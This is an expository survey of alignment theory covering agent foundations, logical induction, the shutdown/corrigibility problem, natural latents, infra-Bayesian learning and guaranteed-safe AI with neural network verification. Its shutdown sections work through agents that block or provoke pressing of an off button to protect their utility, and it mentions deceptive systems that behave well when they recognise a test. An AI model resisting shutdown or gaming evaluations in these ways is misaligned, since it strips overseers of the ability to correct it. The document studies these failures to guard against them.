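*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the agenda, starting from the limits of testing. Two engineers once used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and one of the resulting designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The search would not have found this trick in a simulation that included only the parts the engineers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expect smarter-than-human systems to find much stranger solutions, so they think that designers need more than good test results and a gut feeling, and must also know exactly what problem the system should solve and why this particular system should solve it. The reasons for trusting a particular system have to wait until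 someone can build it, but researchers can work on defining the problem now.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that follows every possible line of play to its end and works backwards to the best move. No computer can search that whole tree, but Shannon's description defines what a practical chess program approximates. A programmer who counts a queen as nine pawns can then ask how often this shortcut would pick the same move as the full search. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description of general intelligence.

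Yudkowsky makes the same case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue published by MIRI and set in a world that has aeroplanes but not Newton's laws or calculus. Alfonso thinks pilots can reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering as they go. Beth works at an institute that studies how to fire an ideal cannonball around an airless, perfectly round Earth so that it never lands. She knows nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon, but anyone who could plot a course there would find the cannonball problem easy, so she takes it as a bad sign that nobody can solve it.

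Beth also values exact problems because people can be wrong about them. If one person claims that a design would do something in a given scenario, another can show that it would not, and the first can look for a fix. Alfonso's plan is too vague for anyone to refute. The builder-breaker game depends on the same precision.

Researchers call this aim *deconfusion*. A short guide to the field, *Deconfusion*, contrasts it with research towards practical application. Agent foundations researchers have strong intuitions that certain things should have formal definitions with provable properties, but according to the guide, they have not found these definitions yet because they are still very confused.

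Exact concepts are needed even more when a system searches for ways around its safeguards. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a program that reads one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, random inputs will not hit one before the universe ends, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one. An ordinarily careful programmer would hide the file of passwords, or encrypt it and hide the key. Someone with what Yudkowsky calls a security mindset would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. The system can still check passwords, and its safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

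Yudkowsky applies this to AI by arguing that developers should never run a system that searches for ways to hurt them, even if they expect the search to find nothing. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to the dialogue, treats a very new kind of system as the hardest case, because its builders have no established practices to copy.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, looks for definitions that still work when something is trying hard to get around them. Suppose engineers worry that a device leaks a secret by radio, so they make sure that the leaked signal has no correlation with the secret. An attacker may still learn something from the signal. If the secret is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, but a signal of 0 reveals that the secret is 0. If the engineers had instead required zero mutual information,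 which measures everything one signal reveals about another, the attacker could learn nothing about the secret from the leak. Wentworth calls a definition like this the "True Name" of a concept. He wants one for optimisers, so that researchers could reliably detect any optimiser inside a trained network.

### An agent inside its own world

Most theories of rational choice treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who acts on the game's world but is not part of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world, which is also why Christiano's story about an AI simulating every atom failed. The agent must reason about itself too, as a physical object made of parts that can change and may work against each other.

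Even the idea of choosing the best action becomes unclear. Soares and Fallenstein use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. An agent that treats its opponent's move as fixed will conclude that defecting always gains it 1. But if the opponent is an exact copy, both will make the same move, so the agent is choosing between 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Nobody has a general rule for such cases, which include opponents that run the same algorithm in another programming language or make the same move only 98% of the time.

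Soares and Fallenstein also ask how an agent could trust a smarter successor that it builds. If the agent could work out everything the successor would do, the successor would not be smarter, so the agent needs general reasons to trust it. If both act only on formal proofs, the agent cannot simply prove that its own reasoning is sound and that its successor reasons in the same way, because Gödel showed that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

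### Logical induction

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes. A person with the full blueprint might still not know which chute the ball will use, because working it out would take too long. They call this person logically uncertain and argue that nearly all practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty.

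Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI defined a standard for reasoning under logical uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the reasoner as a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so its price acts as a probability. Each day the market sets prices and traders respond with orders, while a separate process proves more and more statements. A trader can be any strategy a computer can carry out efficiently.

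*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the logical induction criterion briefly. On any day, a trader's holdings have a range of possible values, one for each way of marking statements true or false that is consistent with what the process has proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these values rise without limit but never fall below some fixed level. The market meets the criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. The limit on losses rules out strategies that seem to work only because the trader can borrow forever, such as doubling the bet after each loss.

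Suppose each statement in a long stream claims that some distant digit of π is 7, and about one in ten is true. If the market prices every statement at 0.5, a trader can sell a share in each, receiving 0.5 and paying out 1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 0.4 per share. The trader's total gains keep growing with each sale, so a market that meets the criterion has to lower its price. If the price falls to 0.02, buyers gain 0.08 per share on average and push it up again. The price has to settle near 0.1, unless some efficient method can pick out the true statements, in which case traders who use it would move each price towards 0 or 1.

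If the trader sold a thousand shares in unchecked statements at 0.5 each and every statement turned out to be true, it would lose 500. To limit its possible losses, it can have only so many unsettled shares at once and must wait for proofs before selling more.

The same kind of argument shows that the market's price for every statement must converge, even if nobody ever proves or refutes the statement. If the price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, gaining at least 0.2 each time. The formal proof has to modify this strategy, because a trader that bought whenever the price was low might keep buying without ever getting the chance to sell, and its possible losses would be unlimited. The rules also forbid orders that jump at a particular price, so the trader has to buy gradually more as the price falls.

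Garrabrant and colleagues use the rule against sudden jumps to prove that such a market can exist. Their algorithm lists the efficient traders, limits their losses and combines them into a single trader. Each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, however the undecided statements turn out. Such prices always exist because orders change smoothly with prices, which allows the kind of theorem that economists use to show that a market has an equilibrium. The gain allowed each day shrinks fast enough that the total stays below a fixed amount, so no trader on the list can win without limit.

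Logical induction solves part of the problem in the agenda. It defines exactly what good reasoning about unproved statements is, and shows that a computer could in principle reason that well. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, much like the full search of the game tree in Shannon's work on chess. The criterion also concerns only long-run behaviour. A market could set absurd prices for its first billion days and still meet the criterion, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in that time.

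### The shutdown problem

Whether people can correct a failed attempt at alignment depends partly on whether the system lets them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to alter it or turn it off. An agent that maximises some measure of success, called its utility, usually expects less utility if someone turns it off, so by default it has a reason to resist.

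Soares and colleagues reject two easy fixes. The first is to penalise the agent for deceiving its programmers, which would give it a reason to search for forms of deception that the penalty does not cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, when engineers should redesign the toaster. The second is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal so that it has to learn from people. An agent that believes the goal is to satisfy people's desires might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, and it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging everyone.

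They study a small model instead. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if they press the button and do its normal work otherwise. It should neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and any new agents it builds should obey the button too.

Suppose that normal work is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4, and that the programmers will press the shutdown button with a probability of one half. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects to get 7. If it blocks the button at a loss of 1, it gets 9, so it blocks the button. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, the agent might do something alarming to get the programmers to press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that setting the value of shutdown too low or too high causes these two failures. A developer could set the two values equal, but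 the value of work changes. If the agent wins a lottery that makes its work more valuable, it has a reason to resist shutdown again.

Stuart Armstrong had suggested a way to keep the two values equal. In Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. A clever system could take control of the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it did not care whether the explosives went off. Soares and colleagues put a version of this idea into their model by adding a correction to the agent's utility whenever the programmers press the button:

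correction = (expected value of the work if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutdown if someone does)

The agent recalculates the correction for each action it considers. In the example, the correction is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. The rows below add a case in which the button is broken and the agent keeps working after someone presses it, which scores −100 on the shutdown measure.

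| What the agent does | Work, if nobody presses | Shutdown measure, if someone presses | Correction | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a working button alone | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Pays 1 to make pressing less likely | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Leaves a broken button broken | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |
| Pays 1 to repair the broken button | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The agent will not sacrifice any utility to interfere with the button or to repair it. It would make the same choice if the broken button scored −1,000,000, because the correction would grow to match. In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button.

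They also found a stranger failure, in which the corrected agent behaves as though the button will never be pressed. This happens because its total always equals the value of its work in the case where the button isn't pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. In a more complicated setting, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down if they fail.

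Soares and colleagues thought that a better theory of counterfactual reasoning might remove the incentive to build the arm. They were more worried about the broken button. Before anyone presses the button, a corrected agent acts exactly like an ordinary worker, which has no reason to use any resources on a button. Its designers therefore have to decide how much work the agent should give up to keep the button working. They have to set a limit, because otherwise the agent might use everything it had to check the button again and again. Soares and colleagues wanted a small case in which they could state the difficulty exactly, and did not intend such buttons for real systems.

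### Later theorems about shutdown

One response is to find out exactly when Armstrong's correction works. *Human Control* (2023) proves that it produces a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions if people stay watchful and can still shut down the agent along with any agents it has built. The agent must also consider every possible instruction to have some chance of arriving, and it must lose nothing by being cautious. These conditions assume away the failures on the building site by requiring that people can stop the machinery. But developers can use them to see what else they would need to arrange before relying on the correction.

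Others have tried to prove that the problem is hard for a much wider class of agents. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems showing that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. Suppose an agent's work is worth 1 a day and shutdown is worth nothing. If the agent values each day half as much as the day before, its future is worth 2, so it will sacrifice at most 2 to avoid shutdown. If it values each day 99% as much as the day before, its future is worth 100. Patience is useful for long projects, so developers cannot easily do without it.

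Thornley's theorems also suggest a way out, which is to drop the standard assumption that a rational agent can compare any two outcomes. Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to run for a long or a short time. If it gave up 1 unit of reward to delay a shutdown, it would get 1 unit less at every length, and it would not count the extra time as a gain. The theorem gives developers a property to aim for, but it doesn't show whether training can produce that property.

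*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Aran Nayebi, contains a broader impossibility theorem. It covers agents that maximise a single stream of reward in an environment they can only partly observe, and that can switch themselves off, after which they receive a reward of 0 for ever. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of this kind. Part of the reason is that an agent will avoid the off switch if carrying on is worth 10, and seek it if carrying on is worth −10. A developer might balance the rewards for one environment, but they will not stay balanced in all the others.

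Nayebi avoids this result by using several rewards in strict order of priority. The agent consults its task reward only to choose among actions that do equally well on the safety rewards, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss of safety. This deals with the balancing problem, but the safety rewards still have to measure the right thing. Soares and colleagues had already found shutdown hard to define for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building, since stopping all the machinery at once might hurt someone.

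*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the problem's requirements. It replaces the button with any request to shut down and limits the problem to specified circumstances. It also drops the rule that an agent should never cause its own shutdown, on the grounds that an agent may rightly encourage people to stop it if it would otherwise cause a catastrophe. Soares and colleagues had a good reason for the rule, since an agent might do harm to provoke a shutdown. A definition would have to allow honest warnings while forbidding harm done for that purpose.

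### Concepts that different agents can share

The ELK report arrived at the problem of matching an AI system's concepts to human ones, which Soares and Fallenstein had listed seven years earlier under the same name, ontology identification. They gave the example of someone who wants a system to make diamonds and specifies the goal in terms of atoms. The system might then adopt a quantum theory in which it is hard to say what counts as an atom.

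*Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives conditions under which a translation between two agents' concepts must exist. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them using different hidden variables, or *latents*. Alice's latent is *natural* if either part alone is enough to work out its value and if, given that value, neither part gives any more information about the other. For example, the temperature of a well-mixed tank of water is close to being a natural latent for two samples taken from opposite ends. Either sample is enough to measure the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one sample give no information about the other.

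The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that accounts for the whole connection between the two parts. Anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could therefore, in principle, calculate the value of Alice's. In the simplest case, where each part reveals the latent exactly, the proof is short:

1. Fix the value of Bob's latent. Since it accounts for the whole connection, the two samples are now independent of each other.
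2. Alice can read the temperature from either sample, and the two readings always agree.
3. If the temperature could still vary, independence would mean that sometimes one sample read hot while the other read cold. The readings never disagree, so the temperature cannot vary.
4. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with exactly one temperature.

If Bob's latent is natural too, the same argument works in the other direction, and the two concepts are equivalent. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that the natural latent conditions are necessary for such a guarantee, so Alice cannot get it from weaker conditions without assuming something else about Bob. They suggest that scientists could use the result to choose concepts that will survive a change of theory. They also suggest that systems that can pass on only a little information, or that cannot rely on any single input, will tend to develop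 natural latents.

The theorem covers less than a builder in the ELK game would need. It assumes that both agents make the same predictions, but the vault's owners were worried about a system that could predict much more than they could. It also doesn't cover the case where the thief leaves a perfect copy of the diamond. The camera's view then no longer shows whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence is not a natural latent for that view and anything else. Even where the theorem guarantees a translation, the agents still have to find out which of their words match. Wentworth and Lorell call the conditions a first step.

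### Learning without a correct hypothesis

An agent inside the world cannot hold a complete model of it, so every hypothesis it considers may be wrong. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, so they may not hold here. Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed *infra-Bayesian* theory for this situation. Its hypotheses can describe some features of the world and leave others open, so each corresponds to a set of probability distributions instead of one. The agent picks the action with the best result under the worst distribution in the set.

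Suppose one slot machine pays out half the time. For another, the agent knows only that the chance of a payout is always between 30% and 90%, and may change from day to day for reasons the agent cannot model. Someone who assumed an average of 60% would play the second machine. The infra-Bayesian agent plays the first, because it compares worst cases and 50% is better than 30%. If the second machine really averages 60%, the agent loses a little by being cautious, but its chance of winning stays at 50% whatever controls the second machine.

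In practice the agent starts without knowing these ranges and has to learn them. Researchers measure how well it learns by its *regret*, the difference between what it earned and what the best cautious choice would have guaranteed. Suppose a proof shows that regret after n rounds is at most 5√n. The agent would then be at most 50 behind after 100 rounds, or 0.5 per round, and at most 500 behind after 10,000 rounds, or 0.05 per round. Its average performance therefore approaches the best guarantee available.

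*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives a learning algorithm for problems like the slot machines, with upper limits on its regret and proofs that no algorithm can do much better in certain respects. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory to a wider range of decisions, including reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards as it acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents of this type with ordinary ones and reports the result in its title. This line of work is much closer to mainstream machine learning theory than logical induction is. But its guarantees hold only if the true behaviour lies within one of the agent's sets. An agent that wrongly ruled out the second machine falling to 10% might choose the wrong machine, while very wide sets would make an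 agent too cautious to be useful.

### Do the theorems apply to neural networks?

A theorem about idealised agents applies to a trained network only if the network fits the definitions. Testing cannot show whether a network meets the logical induction criterion, because any finite record of its probabilities is consistent with the criterion. The shutdown theorems assume an agent with a fixed utility function that always picks the best action. Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with rewards. They never write down a utility function for it, and it may not have one.

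*Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* takes this objection further. Its author believes that a system can think well without much will of its own, and that people may build powerful AI by combining specialised parts that are not agents. If this is right, many of the theorems describe a kind of system that developers need not build. The author would prefer a field called "foundations of intelligent systems".

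Some researchers in the field have found similar gaps in their own theory. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth describes coherence theorems, which imply, roughly, that any system others cannot trick out of its money must act as though it maximises some expected utility. He tried to find the utility function of a financial market and learned that even an ideal market, which nobody can exploit, generally does not have one. Trained networks might well be further from the ideal than markets are. *Agents are dangerous*, another part of the guide quoted earlier on deconfusion, concedes that it is very unclear how much a system that is only roughly an agent would behave like an ideal one.

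Yudkowsky replies through Beth that critics connect the mathematics too directly to the design of real rockets, since nobody intends to build the cannon. Even very simplified calculations show that a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss it, and she sees no reason to think that wind and friction will help. Soares and Fallenstein similarly hope to understand problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. They accept that their work may turn out to be irrelevant because they are starting so early, but think that failing to prepare is the larger risk. Wentworth's reply is more specific, because his "True Name" for an optimiser would be a tool for examining trained networks. If he found this True Name, researchers could check each network for an optimiser, so it would matter much less whether networks are ideal agents.

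The rocket analogy holds only if idealised agents and trained networks obey the same laws, as cannonballs and rockets do. Critics doubt this, and nobody has yet shown it, whereas astronomers could check the laws of motion against the planets. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that the field does not fit the usual picture of science, in which a theory explains something that people have observed, or that of mathematics, in which theorems need not describe anything real. One reader of the post at first resisted the claim that the field needs no experiments, thinking that if a theorem covers a class of agents that includes humans, researchers should test it on humans to make sure that they are not fooling themselves. A passage in the post then helped the reader understand Altair's view. Such tests would still give the field a check like the one Beth's planets provide, although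 a theorem that holds for people might fail for an artificial network.

Other people interested in the field would loosen its connection with alignment. One compared it to non-Euclidean geometry, describing it as the study of a strange world in which agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist. Another thought that agent foundations should study agents for their own sake, even if concern about AI was the reason for starting. This avoids the objection but gives up the claim that the mathematics is needed to aim a powerful system safely.

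The results about failure seem more useful for real systems than the guarantees. A guarantee that holds for ideal agents may fail for a network that departs even slightly from the ideal. Developers can at least look for the failures found in a three-step model. If they compensate a network for whatever it loses by accepting shutdown, they should check whether it also neglects the off switch, and whether it starts taking gambles that end in shutdown when they go badly. They can test for both without settling whether the network is really an agent.

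## Proofs about a model of the world: provable and guaranteed safety

Guaranteed safety researchers do not have to settle whether a network is an agent, because they try to prove something about the effects of its outputs. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the approach. It defines a *guaranteed safe AI* system as one with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a proof that bounds the chance that it will not.

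Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a chemical tank, and the specification is that the temperature must stay below 50°C. In the world model, the tank warms by at most 3 degrees a minute when the cooling is off and cools by at least 1 degree a minute when it is on. The tank starts below 45°C. The AI proposes to read the temperature every minute and run the cooling whenever the reading is 45°C or more. The proof is short:

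1. If the tank is below 45°C, the cooling is off, and a minute later the tank is still below 48°C.
2. If the tank is at 45°C or more, the cooling is on, and a minute later the tank is cooler than it was.
3. The temperature therefore never reaches 48°C.

A test would try some of the ways the tank might warm up, while the proof covers every way the model allows. Nobody needs to know how the AI arrived at its rule or what it was aiming for, as long as the AI can affect the tank only through the cooling.

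Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests cannot give this kind of assurance for powerful systems. If a self-driving car covers a million miles and its test driver never has to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. A deceptive system might also behave well because it recognises a test. Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI to follow the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. (By then, engineers had a great many collapses to learn from.)

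### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Part | Weakest level | A level in between | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Level 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
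| Safety specification (0–7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Level 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | Level 10: a sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read and check |

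Strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above, where the developers at least know how much they have left unchecked. Levels can vary within one system. For example, engineers might have a rigorous model of their own sensors but a much weaker one of how people will behave.

The specification is easy to write for a tank but hard for a chatbot. To ensure that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, developers need a very detailed world model, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. They could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes, which is the ELK problem. A Level 4 specification raises a similar difficulty. Its top level is written in logic, but it uses neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states, and a network meant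 to connect the word "diamond" to the vault's contents might instead have learned to recognise pictures of diamonds.

### Checking proofs from an untrusted system

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research had earlier made a bolder case in *Provably safe systems* (2023), calling proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They build on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it will meet a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

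This works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People have to trust the checker but not the system that found the proof, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.

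Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI systems write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. People would write the specifications, with AI helping them to be thorough. The deployed programs would mostly not be neural networks, which look too messy inside to verify. Instead, networks would discover algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code. In a 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which a network had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the algorithm as a Python program. The researchers then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training.

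Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the same check to physical devices. A graphics chip would run only programs that come with a proof, and a DNA synthesis machine would fill only orders that come with one. They argue that proofs are necessary because a computer has only finitely many states. If a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it. But that argument treats the computer as a mathematical object. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

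### What a proof covers when the model is slightly wrong

Suppose the tank's model now includes a small chance that a pump will fail, and someone proves that the chance of overheating within 1,000 steps is at most one in a million. This bound holds only in the model. Suppose also that at each step the real tank has up to a 0.0001 chance of doing something the model rules out.

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give the formula for a simple case like this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, it stays right for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Here that is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The proof's bound of one in a million holds only while the model is right, so the guarantee about the real tank is only that it overheats with probability at most about 0.095.

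| Chance per step that the model is wrong | Bound on real failure over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.000002 |
| 0.000001 | about 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | about 0.095 |
| 0.001 | about 0.63 |

A better proof would hardly help. Even a proof that the tank never overheats in the model would only lower the bound at an error rate of 0.0001 from 0.095168 to 0.095167. The engineers would have to reduce the model's error to around one in a billion per step to get a real guarantee close to the proven one.

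The figure of 0.095 is an upper limit on the risk, which could be much lower because many errors do no harm. For example, if the tank once warms by 3.1 degrees in a minute, it still stays below 50°C. Engineers could include that margin in the model, but they would need evidence about how large the errors can get.

Developers can also shorten the period a proof covers. Over ten steps, the same error rate gives a bound of about 0.001. But a hundred runs of ten steps add up to the same 1,000 steps, so this helps only if someone checks between runs that the model still fits the world and stops the system if it doesn't.

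The calculation also assumes that model errors happen by chance at a steady rate. An AI that searches for the plan that does best in the model will tend to find places where the model is too optimistic. The evolutionary search that built a radio out of circuit-board tracks exploited a similar gap. A model that is wrong once in 10,000 ordinary steps might be wrong far more often on the steps the AI's search selects.

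### What current tools can verify

Most work on verifying trained networks concerns *local robustness*. A verification tool starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and tries to prove that no small change to the image, such as altering every pixel by up to 1%, can change the answer. It does this by working through the network layer by layer and calculating a range that must contain each value.

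These ranges can quickly become too wide to be useful. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which each lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds the two results. A tool that tracks only ranges gives a range of −4 to 4 for the total. But the total is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A tool that also tracks how each value depends on the inputs can give a tighter range, but it needs much more memory.

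If the range is still too wide, the tool splits the problem into cases. In a network that uses the function max(x, 0), each neuron can be in one of two states, so twenty undecided neurons give about a million combinations. Tools can discard many of these, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

The size of network the tools can handle depends on the network's structure. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with over a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer. This took about 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics chip, or half as much on each of two. With one of their two methods for splitting the work between chips, they had to use the cruder ranges in places on deeper networks. The bounds stayed correct, but they were off by more than 700 on one six-layer network, compared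 with about 5 on a four-layer one. The other method kept the bounds exact, and they used it to complete a proof for a network that sorts small images into 100 classes.

For transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, the sizes tested are much smaller. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which reports state-of-the-art results on several standard problems, includes a test on an image transformer with about 76,000 parameters. A language model with 100 billion parameters would be more than a million times larger. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the verification of transformers as underexplored. It also notes that verification tools make small changes to the numbers that represent each word, and that the changed numbers may not correspond to any other word, so a proof of robustness to these changes has limited practical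 meaning for a language model.

Verification of small networks is still improving quickly. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, tested a new method on five networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. The method raised verified accuracy, the share of images for which a tool can prove that the correct answer is robust, by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

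Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks at an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools. Each tool has at most six hours for a set of related problems. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

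Their report also describes a small version of the model-error problem. Many of the tools treat a network as if it computed with exact numbers, but computers round. A tool may find an input that breaks the property in exact arithmetic, but the network may pass on that input when the organisers run it, or the reverse. In 2026 the organisers specified the software and hardware used to decide such cases, and acknowledged that another setup might give a different result on inputs very close to the boundary. So even a proof about a network alone is about a model of that network, which may not exactly match the network as run.

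Formal verification of large programs is further along. The operating system kernel seL4 has a full formal proof, though it took an enormous amount of work. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) uses this case to show how little such proofs cover. The engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

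Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Her example of a physical system is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in a simulation. The designers modelled the soft rubber of the bat, the hardest thing to simulate, with three extra springs, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. The robot shows that a rough model can be good enough for a task. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has a certified bound on the error of those springs, so the robot is not an example of a guarantee. In the comments, a defender of the approach conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

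Some advocates' approaches do not require verifying large networks. Ammann writes that guaranteed safe AI does not aim to prove anything about the insides of a large AI model. Omohundro wants a "gatekeeper" between the model and the world that accepts a proposed action only if it comes with a valid proof. The tank's verifier works this way. Limits on the size of networks that can be verified still matter if the world model contains neural networks, or if developers need to know something about an AI that no gatekeeper controls. ARC also wants to predict what a network will do, but has looked for estimates that are looser than proofs.

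### What AI provers change

Tegmark and Omohundro describe finding a proof as a search through an enormous number of possible symbol strings. If each symbol has two possible values, a 40-symbol proof is one of about a trillion candidates. A prover that can split the task into two separate 20-symbol proofs has only about two million candidates to search. They hoped AI would learn to find such splits well, as human programmers already do when they divide a program into parts.

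AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that one system proved 56.5% of MetaMath's theorems in 2020 and another proved 82.6% in 2022. According to Ammann, the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in about a year. Provers have improved greatly since she wrote, so finding proofs may soon stop being the main obstacle. Only a few critical systems use verified software today, but it might become cheap enough for ordinary servers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a prover that only ever interacts with a formal proof system and never learns much about the outside world, so that it would have little chance to do harm.

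However, a prover only works on the statement it is given. If the chemical in the tank becomes dangerous at 40°C and an engineer has written 50°C, a better prover will only find a useless proof sooner. The same is true if the model underestimates how fast the tank can warm.

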